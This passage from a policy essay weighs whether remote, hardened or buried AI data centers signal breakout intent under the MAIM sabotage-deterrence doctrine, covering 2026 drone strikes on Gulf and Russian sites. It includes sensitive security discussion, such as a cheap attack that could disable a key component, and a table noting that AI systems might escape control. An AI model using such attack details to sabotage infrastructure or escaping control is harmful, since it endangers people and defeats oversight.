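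The Commission proposed that Congress give the executive branch authority and money for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. Congress would also direct the defense secretary to give AI equipment a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others. The recommendation names no site and does not call for fortification. The desert compound comes from Hendrycks and colleagues, who describe where they think such a program would lead.

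A more detailed plan came from Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on the security implications of AI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) draws on a year of interviews with more than 100 specialists, including former special forces operators, intelligence professionals and data center executives. It argues that the right kind of project could give the United States a decisive and possibly permanent advantage over its adversaries. The plan's first priority is to delay China's progress toward superintelligence, and it calls for offensive operations against rival projects from the start. A rival that read the plan would have little doubt about the purpose of a data center built under it.

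Harris and Harris want the project's data centers on undeveloped land far from cities, for example in the middle of the United States. Like Hendrycks and colleagues in their MAIM proposal, they want few people nearby if an attack comes. But they also favor remote land because adversaries would find it harder to observe or infiltrate, and because city records and public information requests could reveal sensitive details. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, want rivals to be able to see and reach the site. The two plans would therefore put data centers in much the same places for partly opposite reasons, so a rival could not tell from location alone which plan the government had adopted.

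Harris and Harris also call for new buildings, since teams studying existing data centers had preliminarily concluded that they could not reach the required security. Edouard Harris warned in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that dozens of sites could therefore become "stranded assets." In April 2025 he and his coauthor wrote that the country might need to break ground on a fully secure, gigawatt-scale data center within months. They thought gas plants to power such projects could be ready in just over two years if the government removed permitting and supply obstacles. A rival that learned of the plan would see a closing window much like the one described above.

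Harris and Harris propose fairly modest physical protection. They say that nobody can build an impenetrable fortress and that the project could not succeed by hiding behind walls anyway. They want defenses strong enough that an attacker would have to leave evidence, so that the United States could identify the culprit and threaten retaliation. Much of the work would be cheap. A former special forces operator told them that an attack costing under $20,000 could destroy a key component of a data center, and the data center's security lead thought repairs would take at least six months. Harris and Harris estimate that defending against such an attack would cost a few hundred thousand dollars.

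Their more expensive measures are mostly meant to prevent espionage, such as keeping servers away from the building's walls so that spies cannot pick up the electromagnetic signals that computers give off. The public version of the plan, which is heavily redacted, does not call for burying the data centers. A satellite image of such a site might show little more than a large rural campus with an unusual layout. The published proposal that most openly seeks lasting dominance might therefore produce buildings that look less fortified than a commercial data center in a war zone.

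A government can also protect a project by threatening anyone who attacks it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes that the United States commit to specific responses, such as sanctions and diplomatic consequences, if a state steals model weights or attacks American AI infrastructure. Delaney puts a promise of severe retaliation on the racing list, next to hardening. Such threats work against MAIM because they make sabotage riskier for a rival. But they are weak evidence that a government plans a breakout, since almost any government would threaten to punish attacks on its most valuable industry.

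None of these documents is government policy. The Commission can only advise Congress, and Gladstone AI is a private firm. But a rival may not separate the government from private companies and advisers the way Americans do. Patell and Guest cite research on how the Chinese military reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. Chinese military researchers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. If they still think this way, a company that hardened a data center just to protect its investment could alarm Beijing almost as much as a government project would.

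## The case that protection is prudent and stabilizing

Drones have already wrecked data centers in the Gulf and in Russia, and defenders of hardening argue that a company that leaves its servers exposed to reassure a foreign government may lose them. Some also argue that protection makes a crisis less dangerous for everyone, because a state whose AI projects can survive an attack need not rush them or strike first. The evidence that protection is prudent is much stronger than the evidence that it is stabilizing.

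### Exposed sites invite attack

Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College argued for defending data centers in a June 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point. They write that data centers are attractive targets because they are large, fixed and costly, and depend on local power, water and data lines that an attacker can hit instead. One strike also hurts every organization that relies on the site.

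Vogt and Kollars write that an attacker may want to impose costs, signal resolve or disrupt military operations. These aims have nothing to do with superintelligence, which is a problem for MAIM. Its supporters want data centers to stay vulnerable so that rival superpowers can stop a breakout, but a site that China or the United States can attack is also vulnerable to a regional power with cheap drones. It is vulnerable to terrorists too, who Vogt and Kollars expect will see data centers as symbols of the West.

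The value at each site is also growing. Vogt and Kollars describe American plans for an 11-gigawatt site in Texas, a 7.2-gigawatt site in Montana, and a campus in rural Utah with its own gas pipeline and a 9-gigawatt power station. At Epoch AI's estimate of about $30 billion per gigawatt, the Texas site would cost around $330 billion, including chips. Vogt and Kollars conclude that data centers are now "key terrain," a military term for ground that gives a marked advantage to whichever side holds it, and that commanders need to plan how to defend them.

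They are less worried about sites inside the United States and China, where distance and borders protect against all but the most aggressive attacks. They worry most about sites in northern Europe, the Middle East and parts of Asia. In Taiwan, for example, companies are building data centers in the south, far from the capital, and China might want to seize them intact during an invasion. Hardening them would not help much, since a data center that survived the bombing would be more useful to the invader.

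Location affects how a rival should read hardening. A blast-resistant roof in Dubai is easy to explain as ordinary caution, because Iran has already attacked data centers nearby. The same roof in Texas is harder to explain that way. Saboteurs with small drones could still reach the site, but few states could hit it with missiles, and a rival might wonder why the owner expected a missile attack.

In October 2026, soon after Ukrainian drones struck Russian data centers, Connor Martin wrote *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* for the Council on Foreign Relations. Martin argues that data centers are vulnerable because of their size, fixed locations and interdependent systems. An average data center has covered about 100,000 square feet, but the first plan for the Stargate campus in the United Arab Emirates covered ten square miles. The United States had just moved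 bombers based in Britain out of danger, whereas owners cannot move such a site. They may also struggle to replace lost equipment. The Russian sites, for example, held American chips that Russia cannot easily buy again.

Martin thinks that governments and companies can reduce these risks. Nobody is likely to cover a ten-square-mile campus with concrete, though, so the practical choices are air defenses, thicker walls around the parts that are hardest to replace, and spare capacity elsewhere. There is some evidence that spare capacity helps. Most Amazon customers recovered from the March strikes by moving to other regions and using backups, Martin reports, although Amazon could not restore data held only at two of the damaged sites.

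The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* (November 2025) proposes that Washington designate data center clusters important to both the economy and the military as "National Compute Nodes." These would get priority access to power and equipment, backup systems hardened against attack, and physical defenses like those of major ports and air bases. The government would also encourage companies to spread data centers across regions so that no single disaster or attack could paralyze national decision-making. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) calls the continuity of computing a national security priority because federal agencies are adopting AI systems that act without human oversight or supply the main basis for decisions.

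Supporters of these proposals rarely discuss how an official list of sites critical to military readiness would help an attacker. The list would give the attacker the sites' locations. It would also provide the beginnings of a legal argument for striking them, since a data center's lawfulness as a target usually depends on military use. The owners would then need more protection than before.

Some protection would not look like fortification. Delivery times for large transformers, which connect a data center to the grid, have grown from under a year to several years. The Foreign Policy Research Institute recommends a national reserve of key grid components and that military commands rehearse working with backup computers and rerouted power. Spare transformers could cut the outage after a missile strike from years to weeks. A rival could still interrupt a training run by hitting the power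 supply, but could no longer shut the site down for long that way.

### Riding out a strike

In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it and responding afterward, instead of firing at the first warning. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply this idea to the path toward artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They wrote the paper for RAND, a research organization that often advises the US government.

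Frelinger and Mueller think an all-out race to AGI is dangerous and is driven by the belief that the first state to get there will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. To deter conflict without disrupting American progress, they recommend making the American AI ecosystem more resilient and developing ways to counter adversaries' AI-enabled weapons. They want the United States to avoid disaster whatever course the technology takes and to keep its options open, and they say their strategy is not meant to win the race or slow it down.

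A resilient ecosystem is a broader goal than a hardened building, since dispersal, backups and spare parts would all contribute to it. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr's essay for RAND's center on the geopolitics of AGI, is more specific about physical protection. Mazarr wants to ensure that nobody can launch a preemptive strike against American AI. His steps include hiding and dispersing parts of the system, hardening targets, adding redundancy and actively defending sites against physical and virtual attack.

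In the earlier example, which used invented numbers, a rival values stopping a real breakout project at 100 units and loses 20 by striking a remote site. The example assumed that a strike always works. If protection makes a strike less likely to work, the rival has to be surer that the site is running a real breakout project before it attacks.

| Chance that a strike stops the project | How sure the rival must be that the project is real before a strike is worthwhile |
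|---|---|
| 100% | More than 20% |
| 50% | More than 40% |
| 25% | More than 80% |
| 20% or less | No level of certainty is enough |

This benefits an innocent owner, since a suspicion of 30% would no longer be enough to provoke an attack on a moderately protected site. However, the same protection works equally well for a breakout project, and the rival might turn to heavier weapons instead of giving up. The table also covers only finished sites, and during construction the rival faces the closing window described earlier.

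Protection could also reduce the owner's incentive to rush. Mazarr argues that under MAIM, a state that reaches superintelligence before it is attacked could then block the other side's attack. An exposed state that expects sabotage therefore has some reason to rush, and might skip safety tests. If its data centers could survive an attack, it could pause a training run to investigate an alarming result without worrying that an attack during the delay would end the project.

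But protection makes patience possible without guaranteeing it. An owner might use the extra security to press on, confident that nobody could stop it, and commercial competition could keep it rushing anyway. MAIM's supporters would add that a state deterred from starting a breakout has no reason to rush through one.

The claim that exposed data centers tempt their owners to strike first is weaker. A government with vulnerable nuclear missiles might fire them in a crisis because it would otherwise lose them. But if China destroyed America's data centers, American missiles would still work, so exposed data centers would give the United States little reason to strike first.

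The temptation to strike first would grow if armed forces came to depend on those servers for intelligence and targeting. The Foreign Policy Research Institute argues that they already do, since the Pentagon's networks use the same commercial power supplies and servers as industry. A general who expected to lose the servers in the first hour of a war would have a reason to start it. The institute's article also gives an example of how to remove that fear. When Russian missiles hit Ukraine's command infrastructure, Ukraine moved its intelligence and targeting data to cloud services and kept operating with little disruption, without having to harden the buildings that Russia had hit.

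### What silos and submarines did

Defenders of protection draw their main precedent from the Cold War, which they read in the opposite way from MAIM's supporters. Mazarr says that MAIM inverts the logic of mutual assured destruction. In his account, the nuclear peace held because both sides kept a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack, so neither could launch a successful first strike. It did not come from each side constantly threatening to attack the other's forces.

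Pimpale explains in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that a disarming first strike would have to destroy almost all of an enemy's missile silos, mobile launchers and nuclear-armed submarines. Suppose the Soviet Union had attacked the 1,000 Minuteman silos with warheads that each had an 80% chance of destroying their target. One warhead per silo would leave 200 missiles, and two per silo would still leave 40, enough to destroy dozens of cities. The submarines would be untouched. Such an attack was pointless, so neither side needed to rush in a crisis.

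Hardening did not keep missile silos safe indefinitely, though. Once a single missile could carry several accurate warheads, it could threaten several silos, and by the late 1970s many American strategists feared that the Soviet Union could destroy most of the Minuteman force. Submarines kept the deterrent secure because they were hard to find. Large data centers are more like silos, since they cannot move and satellites can find them. If owners harden them, attackers will probably build better weapons, and the owners may have to keep adding protection.

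The precedent also fits some of Mazarr's recommendations better than others. The superpowers hardened their silos where satellites could see them, so each could count the other's. Mazarr recommends hiding parts of the American AI system, but also learning as much as possible about Chinese AI and offering China transparency. If both countries hid parts of their systems, each would know less about the other's. Hardening data centers openly would protect the chips and still let a rival see where they were, though not what they were being used for.

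Mazarr's case against MAIM has a similar tension. He doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. If he is right, hardening takes little away from a rival, which had no realistic way to attack those targets anyway. But it also adds little protection against that rival, so the best remaining reason for it is the risk from weaker attackers. A non-nuclear attack by a rival may be getting easier as companies concentrate their chips. Vogt and Kollars imagine a future in which much of a large economy depends on a few dozen very large campuses, which would be far easier to hit than hundreds of targets.

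### A silo stores power, and a data center can create more

Critics of the comparison with missile silos say that silos protected something different, a state's power to retaliate. A missile posed roughly the same threat after ten years in a silo as it did at the start, and a state could use it only at the risk of being destroyed itself. A training site can produce something new every few months, and if one of those products gave its owner lasting dominance, hardening the site would have protected the work that led to it.

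The two kinds of protection could work against each other. Pimpale argues that AI-accelerated research could make a disarming nuclear strike practical. A hardened data center that helped design the weapons for such a strike would be closer to a protected weapons laboratory than to a silo, because it would endanger the silos and submarines that make first strikes pointless.

Mazarr replies that no single product is likely to do this, because superintelligence will emerge unevenly through many small steps, with large gains in some fields and small ones in others. Mazarr argues that biology and strategic decision-making are too complex for intelligence alone to master quickly, and that scientific discoveries still need testing and factories. A rival would then have time to respond to each advance, and a protected site would not make its owner unbeatable overnight. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026),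 a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, similarly argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to apply it to valuable tasks at a reasonable cost, and would sometimes fail.

These forecasts matter more to the dispute than the physical hardening of data centers. If AI systems begin to design their own successors, the small steps could come too fast for a rival to respond. Mazarr accepts that a single profound threshold could change the situation and that perceptions will matter at least as much as reality, but also observes that neither government seems to expect a sudden transition so far.

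Gradual progress would not reassure every state equally either. Two states with similar AI programs could both harden their sites and keep matching each other, but a state that was years behind would see hardening as protection for the leader's advantage, and slow progress would only give it longer to worry. Mazarr partly answers this by recommending steady investment so that the United States never falls decisively behind. China would also need to be able to keep up, and American export controls on advanced chips make that harder.

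Frelinger and Mueller's strategy offers a second answer because it does not rely on every state keeping up with its rivals. A state that can counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons has less to fear from the data center that helped create them, and so less reason to attack it. Countermeasures would at least give a lagging state an alternative to striking, though it is unknown whether they would be affordable or keep pace with the weapons.

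The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that states deliberately leave their data centers vulnerable instead of hardening them, under a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction." But the plan also has humanity delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public, and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Each state would accept exposed data centers in return for knowing that its rivals' data centers were exposed too, their progress slowed, and their research public. A state that left its sites unprotected without such an agreement would take on the risk and get much less in return, so hardening is easier to excuse until an agreement exists.

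### A proposal to plan for strikes on China

*Superpowers and AGI*, published on August 27, 2026, also contains the best-known recent proposal to consider attacking Chinese data centers. Its author, Jacob Stokes, worked on national security in the Obama administration and is now deputy director of CNAS's Indo-Pacific program. The report examines what Washington and Beijing would do if AGI were close or already existed, but does not predict when it will arrive.

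Stokes's report recommends that American officials rehearse when and how they might intervene to keep China from building AGI. The options resemble the rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes as writing that a state in second place could sabotage the leader's systems by infiltration or cyberattack, and that data centers "can be bombed with conventional munitions." The French technology site Developpez, in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, quotes the report as calling bombing the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war.

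CNAS also recommends setting up diplomatic channels with China and putting AGI on their agenda. Stokes proposes that Washington prepare to consider strikes, alongside many other measures. At an online event in early September, Stokes said agencies including the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. Planners would also have to decide which sites to hit and with what weapons.

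Much of that nuance is lost by the time the proposal reaches foreign readers. The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026) put the idea in its headline for Malaysian readers. A former White House official has proposed working out how to bomb large data centers with ordinary munitions, and blast-resistant concrete and air defenses are the obvious response to that threat. A Chinese official responsible for such a data center could order them without believing that Washington has adopted the plan, even if the site only ran shopping apps.

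MAIM gives builders the same reason to harden. Hendrycks and colleagues expect sabotage even when a rival's fears are misplaced, so a harmless data center may be attacked by mistake. Yet they also advise rivals to distrust an owner who takes precautions.

As in the earlier made-up example of burial, hardening looks less alarming when more harmless owners do it, and public talk of strikes should encourage them to. But Stokes's scenarios concern a China that is close to AGI, so a real AGI project would have the strongest reason to harden, while the owner of the shopping-app site has to fear only an American mistake. An American analyst would learn little from hardening if the proposal made both kinds of owner much more likely to do it, but hardening would remain a warning sign if the proposal mainly affected the AGI project.

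However, mistakes are a serious possibility. CNAS describes China's approach to AGI as messy and still developing, and finds that AGI is not the guiding goal for Chinese researchers that it is in Silicon Valley. If so, most large Chinese data centers would have other purposes. Some of these are military. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, a 2024 Chinese initiative includes plans for more than 300 data centers that explicitly combine commercial and defense work. A defense ministry has ordinary reasons to harden such buildings, as it would an air base.

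Mazarr suggests a way to remove the excuse for hardening. The United States and China could formally promise not to preempt each other's AI progress, and Washington could make the promise part of its official doctrine. If Beijing believed it, a harmless Chinese data center would have less need for hardening, so American analysts could learn more from seeing a hardened one. Mazarr concedes that there is too little trust between the two countries for promises alone to solve the problem. An American exercise to rehearse stopping Chinese AGI would give Beijing even less reason to believe such a promise.

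## The case that location and construction tell rivals little

Skeptics have two independent reasons to doubt that rivals will infer much from a data center's location or construction, though advocates of remote siting, opponents of fortification and defenders of hardening all assume they will. Companies choose remote land mostly for commercial reasons, so a rival learns little about their motives from the choice. And if no rival could realistically stop a superintelligence project by force, rivals have little reason to care whether the site is remote or hardened.

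### Why companies build in the countryside

*Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas* (Seets and Radde, 2026), a Pew Research Center article, reports that 67% of planned U.S. data centers are in rural areas, while 87% of those now operating are in urban ones. It gives no cause for the shift. Vogt and Kollars, who use the same percentage in their Modern War Institute article, add that energy is cheaper in rural areas.

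The 67% is a rough figure, drawn from the industry database Data Center Map as of February 19, 2026. Seets and Radde counted a site as planned even if a developer was only holding the land, so some of the more than 1,500 projects may never open. They counted a small server hall the same as a gigawatt campus. They also used the Census Bureau's categories, which treat everything outside an urban area as rural, so a site just past the last suburb counts as rural. Nine in ten data centers are within five miles of another one, so a huge, isolated site in a desert would be much more unusual than the 67% suggests.

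Still, the new sites seem to be farther from people. About 38% of Americans live within five miles of an operating data center. The planned ones would increase the number of facilities by about half but put only another 4% of Americans within that distance, partly because some developers are adding to existing clusters.

Companies choose most data center sites for power, land and local consent, and the need for electricity explains much of the move to remote areas. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* treats power as the main constraint on location and finds that distance from users matters little. A signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, while a model needs roughly ten seconds to write a 1,000-word answer, and during training no users are waiting. Companies can therefore build wherever they can get a gigawatt quickly, which in the United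 States often means Texas and other states with plentiful natural gas and lighter regulation. *The Rural Data Center Boom Comes Into Focus*, from the trade publication Data Center Frontier, also ranks the availability of power above transmission delay, and reports that local communities are examining proposals more closely.

The largest planned campuses, the gigawatt sites in Texas, Montana and Utah, follow this pattern and would be hard to fit into any city. The Montana site covers 13,000 acres, and the proposed Utah campus covers 40,000, or more than 60 square miles. But a breakout project would need the same electricity and land, so a rival could not tell from the location whether a site was a breakout project.

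The biggest AI data center in the world is in a city. Colossus 2 belongs to SpaceXAI, part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, and is in the Whitehaven area of Memphis, Tennessee. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), by August it had the computing power of 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, a common yardstick for AI hardware. The company bought an existing warehouse close to a 780-megawatt gas power plant, according to Data Center Map's *xAI Colossus 2*. It also installed gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly because it could get approval there sooner.

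Hendrycks and colleagues would want a data center like the one in Memphis to be built far from the city, but its owner evidently had other priorities. A rival that searched the deserts for the most powerful American project would overlook it. The owner's name also reveals little about who uses the chips, since Anthropic and the coding company Cursor use them alongside SpaceXAI.

### Public land and China's inland provinces

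Local opposition can push a private project onto federal land, where it looks like a government project. Groetzinger (2026) recounts in *Is the Trump administration illegally authorizing data centers on public land?* that after Boulder City, Nevada, voted against a data center on city land, the developer turned to federal land nearby. In June 2026 the Bureau of Land Management amended an existing solar farm permit so that the developer could build a data center instead, without a public comment period or a new environmental review.

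The Bureau of Land Management's *Approved Decision of Townsite Data Center* (2026) describes the 88.5-acre project as part of public lands' growing role in supporting advanced technology. In September an administrative judge in the Interior Department froze the approval, and the bureau later asked to reconsider it. A foreign analyst who read the decision might suspect a state project in the desert, but the developer was there because a town had turned it away.

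More projects may follow. By mid-October 2026 the Center for Western Priorities, a conservation group, had counted 35 active data center cases on public land in six western states, according to EconoTimes' *Group Counts 35 Data Center Cases on U.S. Public Land* (2026). Of these, 17 appear to be applications for campuses and 13 are for roads, water pipelines and other supporting works. Some overlap, so the number of campuses may be lower, and only three of the 35 have authorization. The largest proposals are big enough to interest a rival, including a campus outside Twin Falls, Idaho, that would cover 3,700 acres.

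In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Interior and Energy departments to find federal land for data centers. The Energy Department has identified 16 sites, including one for a proposed $100 billion, 1.8-gigawatt campus in Paducah, Kentucky, according to the Center for Western Priorities' *Data Center Doug wants to manufacture intelligence on your public lands* (2026). The government enriched uranium in Paducah for about 60 years.

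The commercial explanation is weaker when a government chooses the sites and one of them is a former nuclear plant. A rival then has some reason to see a national project, even if private companies pay for the buildings and use them to serve ordinary customers. But it would be inferring this from who owns the land, and the distance to the nearest city would add almost nothing.

China's government has steered data centers inland more openly. In 2022 it launched East Data, West Computing, which develops computing hubs in regions such as Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia to serve the crowded eastern cities. TechRadar's *China is quietly building a data center empire in its poorest provinces* lists Guizhou's attractions as cool weather, cheap land and abundant renewable power. American companies go to Texas or Montana for similar reasons.

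CBS News' *While many Americans resist, China embraces AI data center boom* (2026) contrasts smooth construction in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, with the opposition American companies face. But Chinese villagers also have fewer ways to refuse data centers. Satellite images show that builders demolished villages to make room for them at Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, where Huawei has one of China's largest AI sites.

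The Chinese program is poorly suited to helping data centers survive a war. Several of its hubs are around Beijing, Shanghai and the cities of Guangdong, and the inland ones are not always remote. Horinger, for example, is a county within Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia. An American analyst could still see a military purpose in the program, because in the 1960s Mao's government built factories deep in the interior, including in Guizhou, so that they would survive a war with the United States or the Soviet Union.

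Commercial motives explain remote locations much better than hardened construction. Blast-resistant concrete does not make power cheaper, so an owner who hardens a site is probably worried about some kind of attack. A rival would still have to work out whether the owner feared drones, terrorists or the rival itself.

### The argument that the threat is too weak

The second argument concerns the attacker. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND response to the MAIM proposal published the same month, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubt that either country could hit hundreds of targets in the other without nuclear weapons. Mazarr has since restated their case. Each side's intelligence about the other's progress would also probably be too unreliable to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for attacking. Under MAIM, the two governments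 would watch each other with near-paranoid intensity, and the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

If the first point is right, remote siting matters as little as hardening between the two countries, because neither can strike the other's data centers, even remote ones.

The number of targets depends on what the attacker wants, though. Crippling a national AI industry might mean hitting hundreds of sites, but interrupting one project could take far fewer. Epoch AI guessed in its guide to data centers that companies would keep training their leading models in single data centers for about two years after the guide appeared, because individual sites were growing fast enough to keep up. An attacker would have to hit more sites if a project spread its training across several or was ready to move its work elsewhere.

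Wildeford and Delaney reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work and judge that AI lacks four of them (the first three in the table below, and the last) and that the other three are uncertain. Hendrycks and Khoja replied to these and other critics in September 2025, mainly by arguing that MAIM should not have to resemble nuclear deterrence.

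| Feature of nuclear deterrence | Wildeford and Delaney on AI | Hendrycks and Khoja's position |
|---|---|---|
| Clear red line | AI advances gradually, so a state can creep forward without a moment that provokes a response | Fully automated AI research is a usable line, and vague lines can also deter |
| Visible attack | Dispersed computing or underground sites could hide a project | Poor visibility makes any superintelligence race dangerous, and inspections would help |
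| Known attacker | AI could disguise who was responsible | The risk of sabotage deters whether or not anyone can trace it |
| Ability to retaliate survives | Nobody knows what would survive an attack that used advanced AI | MAIM stops projects early and does not depend on retaliation |
| Retaliation almost surely works | Owners could rebuild, move training or use hardened sites | The largest data centers are too big and hot to bury easily, and most labs have lax security |
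| Weapons stay under control | AI systems might escape control | This danger would give even a country's allies reason to worry |
| Both sides understand the rules | Few governments know about MAIM | Security analysts already grasp the stakes, and norms will change |

Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that a state would dare carry out the threat. They point out that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and that a missile strike on a data center would probably be even more provocative. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

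Hendrycks and Khoja use almost the same example for the opposite purpose. American generals have indicated that they would answer a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force. Nobody knows exactly how devastating it would have to be, yet no cyberattack has taken down the US power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja conclude that a threat can work without a precise red line. This answers the complaint about thresholds reasonably well. But if a vague American threat protects the power grid, it may also protect American data centers from the sabotage that MAIM relies on.

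Hendrycks and Khoja have a stronger reply about timing. Another critic, David Abecassis, argued that an intelligence recursion could finish in days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. They answer that most projections put it at months to years. If waiting for a recursion did leave too little time to act, states could use inspections to enforce an earlier limit.

The RAND authors also objected that sabotage threats give a determined state little reason to stop, because it would lose its program whether it stopped or was attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some states might continue, but argue that even those would have to spend time and money on protection, leaving less for research.

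Much of the evidence MAIM's defenders give that AI projects are vulnerable has nothing to do with buildings. They cite weak information security at most labs and fragile chip supply chains, which a powerful state could block for months or years. A remote or hardened data center would be no harder to sabotage in these ways. So even if MAIM's defenders are right about the threat, the skeptics could also be right that location and construction matter little, at least until information security improves enough to leave missiles as the main option.

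Delaney later estimated a 70% chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he estimated a 60% chance that it would attack American AI seriously enough to delay it by at least six months and, if it did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance that MAIM works as its supporters describe.

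These are one researcher's guesses, but they suggest why the skeptics' second argument is not decisive. The first two steps alone imply a 42% chance of serious attacks, though many would probably be hacking or covert sabotage. Even so, the owner of a site worth tens of billions of dollars might sensibly prepare for a much smaller chance of a missile strike. Delaney adds that strikes on American soil would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan.

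The lack of a clear threshold may make construction more important. A government that cannot tell when a rival's AI has become intolerable will look for something visible, and a large excavation is much easier to see than a training breakthrough. One defender of MAIM, commenting under Wildeford and Delaney's article, wrote that a state could threaten to sabotage a project that tried to build a large underground data center. That would make burial itself a red line, whatever the owner meant to do there. And if the RAND paper is right that rivals would watch each other almost to the point of paranoia, they would probably read too much into a new tunnel.

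### What the two governments are known to watch

There is very little public evidence of how Washington and Beijing interpret each other's data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja say we should assume that Chinese analysts are as alert to the strategic importance of AI as American ones, but they cite no Chinese analyst. Delaney also expects China to track American AI closely, but he notes that influential people in China seem more skeptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. A government that shared those doubts could know the location of every American data center and not be alarmed.

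Mazarr thinks neither government yet expects a sudden transition. He says American officials and AI leaders assume they are ahead and can stay there, while most reports on Chinese official views describe a gradual competition in which applying AI widely matters as much as having the best model. According to these reports, Chinese experts also see long-term advantages in open-source models, which could win China global influence even if they are less powerful. Mazarr is summarizing other people's reports, so this is weak evidence of what any particular official believes. But if his summary is accurate, Beijing is probably paying more attention to which countries adopt its models than to where American companies build data centers.

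There is better evidence of how American researchers outside government study Chinese sites. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) used commercial satellite images to estimate the size of Huawei's campus. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. One zone has far fewer cooling towers on its roofs, so they concluded it probably holds no powerful AI chips. In the other two zones they found four buildings with dense cooling equipment and estimated their combined capacity for computing equipment at 286 megawatts. To judge which buildings were running, they looked for details such as water vapor above a cooling tower and colored ghosting in an image, which indicates that fans are turning.

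They combined this with estimates of Huawei's chip sales and concluded that the site has the computing power of about 81,000 H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of Colossus 2's computing power. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, one of them in Wuhu, an eastern city on the Yangtze.

Cottier and Bye use the site to measure how far China lags in computing and mention its region mainly in connection with cheap energy. Their approach suggests why an analyst might ignore remoteness. If they had ranked the two sites by how remote their regions sound, Inner Mongolia would have seemed more suspicious than Memphis, although the Memphis site has about 14 times the computing power. Their work also shows that construction can be informative, because rooftop equipment helped them distinguish the buildings that probably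 hold AI chips from those that probably do not.

Officials' statements may alarm a rival more than a data center's location or construction. In May 2025 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, whose department manages most federal land, said that "Whoever controls the manufacture of intelligence is going to control the world," according to the Center for Western Priorities' *Doug Burgum wants to build data centers on public lands* (2026). Burgum was promoting data centers to an American audience, and politicians often exaggerate. But a Chinese official who wanted proof that the United States was seeking dominance could still quote this sentence without mentioning that some of the data centers would be in the desert.

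No American or Chinese official seems to have publicly cited the other country's choice of a remote or buried site as evidence of its intentions. Such statements may exist in classified assessments or in Chinese military journals that few foreigners read. Officials have also had little to react to, since nobody is known to have buried a gigawatt data center. Without such statements, the claims that Beijing would be alarmed by a desert compound and that it would accept a hardened site as ordinary prudence both remain American predictions about Chinese beliefs.

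The gap also limits what skeptics can conclude, because officials worried about a site have good reasons to keep quiet. A government planning sabotage would not want to show the owner which features it was watching. If American agencies take up Jacob Stokes's proposal to work out what intelligence would justify a strike on Chinese AI, they will have to decide whether burying a data center counts, though they would probably keep the answer secret.

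## Data centers under attack in 2026 and the turn to hardening

In 2026 two wars gave the owners of large data centers a direct reason to protect them from bombs. Iranian drones hit Amazon's sites in the Gulf in March, and in the autumn Russia and Ukraine attacked each other's data centers. The Emirati and Russian responses include most of the measures that opponents of fortification warn about, such as burial, air defenses and concealment. American and Chinese officials have kept quiet about how they interpret such measures, but the Emirati and Russian owners have given reasons for them, which can be partly checked against the order of events.

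### The strikes in the Gulf

The Iran war began in February 2026 with American and Israeli airstrikes, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. On March 1, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centers, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). Drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates directly, and another landed near a site in Bahrain. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), Amazon reported structural damage, interrupted power and, in some places, water damage from firefighting.

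Amazon divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centers that it keeps apart so that one failure does not spread. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reported in mid-September that data in one of the three Emirati zones was beyond recovery. In Bahrain the damage reached several zones and the whole region was effectively offline, so spreading data centers within one small country had not been enough to keep the region running.

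The Revolutionary Guard's stated reason, that the sites supported military and intelligence work, concerned the war and had nothing to do with superintelligence.

In April Iran's armed forces released a video warning that Stargate UAE could be attacked next. The project is the first gigawatt of a planned 5-gigawatt Emirati campus, and its partners include OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank, so the threat extended beyond Amazon. The video showed a map of the site, whose location had not been public, with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people familiar with the project confirmed that the site was near Al Dhafra Air Base, according to a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times. The base hosts American troops, and Iran had attacked it during the war.

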